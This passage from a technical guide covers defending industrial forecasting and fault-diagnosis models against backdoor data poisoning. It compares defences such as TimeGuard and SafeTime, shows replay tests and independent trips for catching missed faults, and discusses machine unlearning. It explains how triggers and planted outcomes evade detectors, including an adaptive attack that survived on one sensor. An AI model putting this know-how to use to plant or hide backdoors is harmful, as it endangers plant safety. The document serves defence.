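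| Defence | Error without the trigger | Distance from the attacker's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Trigger reconstruction (IMS) | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Retraining on verified data | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Pruning, then retraining on verified data | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Spectral signatures and trigger reconstruction were almost entirely ineffective. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the attacker alters only some of the sensors while these tests score each window as a whole. Suppose a window covers 50 sensors, and a test scores a typical clean sensor 1 and a poisoned one 10. With one poisoned sensor, the average is (49 + 10) / 50 = 1.18. If clean windows vary between 0.8 and 1.2, the test misses the poisoned sensor, although scoring each sensor separately would reveal it.

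Overlapping windows cause another problem. If a diagnosis model takes in 32 measurements at a time, a stretch of five altered readings appears in 36 different windows, some of which contain only one of the five. This makes clean and poisoned training examples harder to tell apart. Defences that look for examples the model learns suspiciously quickly also failed, because the model soon fitted poisoned and clean windows equally well.

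The three perturbation tests did little better than guessing. The best averaged 0.551, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This poor detection is the main obstacle to using them. Nguyen and colleagues also object to the running time, which rose from 2.5 to 278 seconds for 200 forecasts with the slowest test. That is about 1.4 seconds per forecast, which is fast enough for a plant that checks a pump once a minute.

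Retraining on verified data helped somewhat, so a plant can also use its trusted reference set for this purpose. Pruning first removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Walita and colleagues doubt that pruning suits autoencoders, because the inner layers perform the reconstruction and removing parts of them could ruin it.

### Two defences designed for time series

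Nguyen and colleagues' method, TimeGuard, decides separately for each sensor which stretches of data to trust. It begins with a small pool of training data that passes two tests. The first trains a model to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned stretches tend to have larger errors because the link the attacker planted from trigger to forecast doesn't work in reverse. The second test drops stretches that are unusually similar to their neighbours, because planted patterns repeat. The pool then grows during training to about half the data.

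Judging each sensor separately was essential to TimeGuard. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that part, the distance from the attacker's forecast fell from 39.3 to 14.9, about the same as with no defence. TimeGuard needs no verified data, but it made training about 58% longer.

Results were much weaker on the electricity transformer readings, the dataset most like a plant's. Against the same attack, the distance rose only from 0.81 to 1.44, and the error without the trigger rose by about 14%, well above the 5% limit in the paper's abstract. The traffic results may therefore not hold for a plant's own equipment.

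Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, take a different approach. They ignore the trigger and look for the false outcomes that teach the model to respond to it. If a forecasting model learns by minimising squared error, then ideally

forecast with trigger − natural forecast = average planted change

Suppose a reservoir's level would normally stay at 3.0 metres, but the attacker has raised the recorded level by 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 metres after each trigger in the training data. The model learns to forecast 3.5 metres after the trigger. The attacker can vary the individual changes, but if they average zero for a given input, the model does not learn to shift its forecast.

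Their method, SafeTime, searches for these repeated changes in several steps:

1. It finds moments when a sensor, or a group of sensors, moves in a way that is unusual for the time of day.
2. It measures how alike those movements are, and subtracts the likeness found at the same time on other days. If the movements have a similarity of 0.9 and the ordinary daily pattern 0.2, the excess is 0.7.
3. It works out which sensors carry the pattern, and checks that the other sensors cannot explain it.
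4. It replaces the outcomes for each flagged sensor with estimates from the unflagged ones, and leaves the earlier readings alone. The trigger is still in the data, but an ordinary outcome now follows it.

In the main tests of two attacks on five datasets, SafeTime flagged 2,759 of 2,765 poisoned sensors and wrongly flagged 124 clean ones. Obioma and colleagues ran TimeGuard on the same poisoned data for comparison. An attack counts as successful when the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the true value, which can also happen by chance.

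| Defence | Success of the BackTime attack | Success of the TDBA attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 55.1% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 32.0% |
| None, with the trigger removed | 15.1% | 35.5% |

SafeTime reduced the success rate of both attacks to about chance, while TimeGuard had no effect on TDBA, which can leave a delay between the trigger and the false outcome. On weather data, Nguyen and colleagues report some of TimeGuard's best results, but Obioma and colleagues found that BackTime still succeeded 69% of the time. The two groups used different forecasting models and measures, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

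Obioma and colleagues also tested SafeTime against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could try out poisoned data on it. SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 poisoned sensors, missing only one electricity meter. A backdoor confined to that meter survived almost unchanged, with the trigger adding 56.5 percentage points to the attack's success rate before the defence and 55.9 after it.

False flags do more harm when there are few sensors. The weather dataset has only 21 channels, and SafeTime flagged 8 of them when nothing was wrong, which raised the forecasting error by 4.4%. In one attack on that dataset, the error tripled after SafeTime was applied, so engineers should always check how cleaning affects ordinary performance before accepting the cleaned data.

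### From forecasting to fault diagnosis

Neither paper tested a fault diagnosis model. Their results should apply best to detectors that forecast the next reading and raise an alarm when the actual reading differs, since these detectors learn from later readings in the same way as the models the papers tested.

A classifier learns from labels instead. If the attacker puts the trigger into fault records labelled as normal, the false labels correspond to the planted outcomes, and comparing them with repair records may expose them without a search for the trigger. But the backdoors of Walita and of Jean and Kuniyilh put the trigger into genuine normal records, which have no false outcome to find, so SafeTime's main idea does not apply. TimeGuard's search for repeated patterns in single sensors might still help, although steady operation also produces repeated patterns, so the filter could discard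 a lot of healthy data.

SafeTime also depends on a daily cycle in the data and on sensors whose readings can be estimated from other sensors. Demand for drinking water follows a daily cycle, but a chemical plant that runs at constant load may have none. In the traffic and electricity data, the other sensors typically explained more than 90% of a sensor's variation. A pump has far fewer sensors, and its flow and current readings reveal little about early bearing wear, so SafeTime could not reliably replace a suspicious vibration record.

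Before choosing a defence, an engineer can use verified data to test how well each sensor's readings can be predicted from the others. Where the prediction is poor, as it probably will be for vibration, the plant needs an independent measurement of that signal.

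## Catching missed faults in service and recovering

A poisoned model can pass every check before release, and the first sign of trouble in service may be a bearing that fails without an alarm. The plant needs ways to detect missed alarms, and protection that still works when they go undetected.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Suppose a test set has 10,000 windows, and 100 of them (1%) show a critical fault. An unpoisoned model catches 95 of those and classifies 9,603 of the other 9,900 correctly, so its accuracy is 96.98%. A poisoned model misses all 100 and does equally well on the rest, so its accuracy is 96.03%. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point even though recall for the fault drops from 95% to zero.

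A high test score may also be a poor guide to performance on live data. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that had 99.69% accuracy in testing. On a recording of legitimate traffic from the researchers' own computer, it classified all 111 events as attacks. One cause was an input that counted events without adjusting for the length of the recording. Nobody had poisoned this model, and its false alarms were obvious. A similar defect that made a model miss faults could go unnoticed for months.

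### Replaying known faults

A more sensitive test replays verified cases of one fault and counts the misses. Suppose the trusted reference set holds 20 separate bearing failures, and the team investigates if the model misses four or more. If the model's recall is r, the chance of reaching that limit is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × (1 − r)^k × r^(20−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. The table compares this rule with one for a larger set.

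| Verified cases | Investigate at | Chance of an investigation at 95% recall | Chance at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more misses | 2% | 59% |
| 50 | 7 or more misses | 1% | 90% |

A model that misses every instance of the fault always fails either test. Partial damage is harder to detect. A model whose recall has dropped to 80% still passes the 20-case test 41% of the time.

These percentages assume that the cases are independent. Twenty windows from one bearing failure are so alike that they count as little more than one case. Repeating the test on an unchanged model adds nothing, because it should give the same answers. If the answers change without a released update, somebody may have altered the model or the software that prepares its data.

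Testing many faults also produces more false alarms. If the team applies the 20-case rule to ten faults, a sound model will reach the limit for at least one of them about 15% of the time. The team should therefore first check which cases the model missed and whether an older version caught them.

### Faults with only a few recorded cases

Few plants have 20 recorded failures of the same kind. A team with three can investigate after a single miss. That rule would flag a model with 95% recall 14% of the time and one with 80% recall 49% of the time. Catching all three is weak evidence of high recall, since a model with 50% recall does so one time in eight. The model would have to catch 59 out of 59 failures to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%.

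Engineers can add simulated faults to the test cases, for instance by combining the vibration from a recorded failure with healthy readings at different speeds and loads. But many variants of one recording mostly test whether the model recognises that recording. A simulated fault may also be cleaner than a real one and so easier to detect. If the attacker based the poisoned data on last year's bearing failure, the model might miss the next real failure but still detect a clean, simulated version of it.

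The team should report real and simulated cases separately, and a good result on simulated faults should never outweigh a missed real one. The simulator's settings should come from test-bench measurements or the manufacturer, because settings fitted to a poisoned archive could distort the test too.

### Evidence from repairs and physics

Engineers can use every repair to test the model. When a fitter replaces a worn bearing, for example, an engineer should check whether the model raised an alarm beforehand and which fault it diagnosed. A model with 95% recall misses one failure in 20 on average, so a single miss is little evidence that the model is faulty. Two misses in a row would happen by chance in only one of every 400 pairs of failures.

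When the model misnames a fault, the evidence may appear during the repair. For example, a fitter goes to clear a blocked strainer and finds it clean. If the maintenance team closes the job as "no fault found" and nobody tells the engineer responsible for the model, the plant loses that evidence.

Repair records can be misleading if staff inspect only the machines the model flags, because they will then discover a missed fault only when something breaks. Some inspections should therefore be scheduled in advance or chosen at random. CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

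A wrong diagnosis often has an innocent cause. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) imitated common maintenance mistakes, including misaligned sensors and loose mounting bolts, on a working fan at a Greek fibre factory. Models that had diagnosed the factory's fans well made systematic errors under these disturbances. Checking how a sensor is mounted takes a few minutes, so an engineer should do that before investigating the training data.

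A **physics-based residual** is the difference between a measurement and the value a physical formula predicts. Suppose pump 3 lifts 200 cubic metres of water an hour by 30 metres, which takes about 16.4 kilowatts of useful power. At 40 amperes the motor draws about 23.6 kilowatts (assuming a 400-volt three-phase supply and a power factor of 0.85), so the overall efficiency is 69%. At 52 amperes it draws 30.6 kilowatts, and the efficiency drops to 53%.

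Training records cannot affect this calculation if the expected efficiency comes from the manufacturer or from tests on the new pump. The calculation still depends on accurate live readings, and it would reveal little about early bearing wear. A separate temperature sensor or a handheld vibration meter is more useful for bearings.

### When two models share the same poison

A second model can catch a fault that the first was trained to miss. If two models each have 95% recall and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of faults. But if both were trained on the same mislabelled bearing records, they may both miss every bearing failure.

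Two models with different designs can still share poison, because an autoencoder and a classifier may well learn from the same altered historian export. Poison can also reach two models through the maintenance log that supplies their labels, or through a base model from the same contractor.

Training the second model on older data helps only if the copy is also old. An intruder could edit 2023 readings this week, and a new export of those records would contain the changes. The team should use a backup made in 2023 and kept offline since, although this does not protect against poison already in the data at that time.

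As the plant changes, the older model will raise more false alarms, so the team could have an engineer review cases where only the older model reports a fault, instead of alerting the operators each time. If someone falsifies the live sensor readings, both models may be wrong even with clean training data.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

A protective trip stops a machine when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Pump 3 stops at a vibration of 7.1 millimetres per second, regardless of the diagnosis model's output. The trip won't save a worn bearing, but it can stop the pump before the bearing seizes.

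Suppose the pump's bearings fail once every two years, and the trip fails one time in 100 when it is needed. An unpoisoned model warns staff of about 95% of failures in time for a repair, so the trip has to act only once in 40 years on average. The model and the trip both miss a failure about once in 4,000 years. If poisoning makes the model miss every bearing failure, the trip has to act every two years, and it fails to do so about once in 200 years.

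The poison has made an accident 20 times as likely without affecting the trip itself. Engineers should therefore design the trip as if the model did not exist, and the model's apparent success should not be a reason to raise the trip's limit or test it less often. The trip should have its own sensor, and neither the model nor the historian should be able to change its limit. Stopping the machine can also be dangerous. If pump 3 is the only pump that supplies a hospital, the station needs a standby pump or enough stored water to last until the repair is finished.

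**Functional-safety guidance.** Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The main guidance on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

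The report also warns that continuous learning moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and a poisoned update is an extreme case. In fault diagnosis, a conventional trip is much easier to justify than a learned safety function because engineers can test its fixed limit directly.

A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

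CISA's guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That applies to the designs in which a language model makes the final decision about a fault. The guidance also tells operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems. Passing a replay test could be one of these thresholds.

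### Recovering from a suspected poisoning

Suppose a bearing on pump 3 fails in October without an alarm. The team then replays 20 verified bearing failures through the model, and it misses nine. The team does not yet know whether anyone poisoned the model, but it has reason to act.

Operators fall back on independent protection and stop treating the absence of an alarm from the model as a sign that the bearings are healthy. They test the trips and take vibration readings by hand on every shift. The model can stay on, because its alarms are still worth checking. CISA advises operators to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their safety and incident plans, so nobody has to invent them during an emergency.

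To preserve the evidence, the team pauses automatic retraining and any scheduled deletion of logs. It copies the model, training file, labels, preprocessing code and edit logs to storage that the station's ordinary accounts cannot change, and records a hash of each file. It also saves the model's logged inputs and outputs. Investigators can then run the saved inputs through the saved model to check whether the model gave the wrong answer or something changed the answer afterwards.

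*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends considering a range of causes, including poisoning, backdoors, drift, a substituted model, and the possibility that the model worked as intended and still produced a harmful output. Investigators with full access can compare the model's parameters with a known good version, or trace an answer to the training records that influenced it most. The paper treats such findings as indicators, not automatic proof of the cause. Repairing the model doesn't have to wait until the cause is confirmed.

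**The team can find the earliest doubtful data by testing saved versions of the model.** If it has kept 24 monthly versions, it can replay the bearing failures on the middle version, then on the middle version of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About five replays will find the first bad version, provided that recall fell once and stayed low.

The poison may be older than that version. Gradual poisoning starts well before the model misses a fault, and with a 12-week quarantine, even the newest training data was 12 weeks old. The dates on the readings also may not show when the data was poisoned, since someone could have edited a 2022 record in June 2026. The team should compare the archive with backups from several dates to find records that changed.

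The team restores a version of the model trained before the first doubtful change and replays the faults on it before putting it into service. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman point out in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) that attacks on physical systems are often discovered weeks or months later. By then the plant may have deleted the saved version under its retention rules, or the attacker may have tampered with it. Plants should keep offline copies for longer than a missed fault could plausibly go undiscovered.

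Before retraining, the team closes the route that let the false records in, or the next model may learn them again. It trains the new model on data from before the doubtful period and any later records it can verify independently. It then replays every fault in the reference set through the new model, because somebody who altered the bearing labels could have altered others.

An engineer can review past diagnoses by running the clean model on stored live readings from the period when the old model's diagnoses are in doubt. Wherever the clean model finds a fault that the old one missed or classified differently, someone should inspect the machine, starting with critical machines that are still running, because a missed fault may still be getting worse. The team should also warn other sites that use the same base model or training data.

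### Full retraining or removing the bad records

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The simplest way is to delete the records and retrain from scratch. Approximate methods adjust the existing model, which takes less computation but may leave some of the poison's effect.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods on image and language models. They gave each method every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method matched retraining on every attack.

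One method continues training the model on the clean data. It raised the accuracy of a heavily poisoned image classifier from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. But it typically failed to remove poison aimed at particular images. If a plant judged such a repair by overall accuracy, it could put back into service a model that still missed the critical fault.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned samples seem to move a model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, so undoing the change takes more training. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that training on clean data barely affects. *MUBox* (2025) similarly found that how well unlearning worked depended on the type and setting of the attack.

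**Splitting the training data.** Training separate models on parts of the data, as in the voting method described earlier, can also speed up repairs, because only the models trained on bad records need retraining. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*, using a model that locates short circuits in simulated transformer windings. Electromagnetic interference had corrupted the readings for one of the 48 fault conditions, and the researchers knew which one.

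| Method | Accuracy after removing the bad data | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|
| One model, fully retrained | 99.78% | 445 seconds |
| Two parts, one retrained | 99.05% | 222 seconds |
| Four parts, one retrained | 84.39% | 112 seconds |

With four parts, each model was trained on too few kinds of fault to distinguish similar ones. The paper's conclusion combines the speed of the four-part version with the accuracy of the two-part version, which makes the method look better than it is. The two-part version saved less than four minutes, which hardly justifies any loss of accuracy after an incident. An attacker who spread poison across all the parts would remove that saving.

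**Physical limits after unlearning.** Haider and colleagues poisoned a simulated controller for electric vehicle chargers so that it drew 500 kilowatts instead of the 27 a clean controller would draw. After standard unlearning, the controller passed the usual tests, which check that a model no longer reproduces the poison and is accurate on clean data, but it still drew 115 kilowatts. Full retraining brought it back to 27, as did a version of the unlearning method that penalised violations of physical limits.

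An average of 18.7% of test cases for the charging controller and a solar controller still broke a physical limit after standard unlearning, compared with 0.9% after full retraining. The exact percentages are doubtful because the paper's separate results for each limit are much higher, even for a clean charging controller. These models control equipment and do not diagnose faults, but the result is a good reason to replay all known faults after unlearning.

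Full retraining works only if the team has removed enough of the poisoned records. Suppose the archive has 40 genuine windows of bearing failure, and an attacker has added 100 similar ones labelled as normal. If the team removes 80 of the false windows, 20 of the remaining 60 (33%) are mislabelled, and a flexible classifier will probably recognise the fault. If the team removes only 50, then 50 of the remaining 90 (56%) are mislabelled, and the retrained model will probably still miss it.

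Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on photographs in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. They corrupted 1,000 training images in three ways and assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 100% of them. On average, the original network classified 35% of the corrupted images correctly, and a network retrained without the ones investigators had found classified 54% correctly.

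Their own method, REM, reached 81% with about the same accuracy on clean images. It adds spare neurons to the network, trains it so that the corruption collects in those neurons, and then removes them. REM might help a plant that can't find all its false records, but Schoepf and colleagues tested it only on images. Many older methods need a nearly complete list of the bad data, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when investigators have identified less than 80% of it.

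Most plants can avoid the problem by discarding all the data from the doubtful period, including older records that somebody may have edited during it. This removes false records that nobody has found, but also genuine ones. The team can restore the records of rare faults one at a time, after checking each against an invoice, an independent measurement or a backup from before the doubtful period. Diagnosis models are often small enough to retrain in minutes or hours, so checking these records will usually take longer than retraining.
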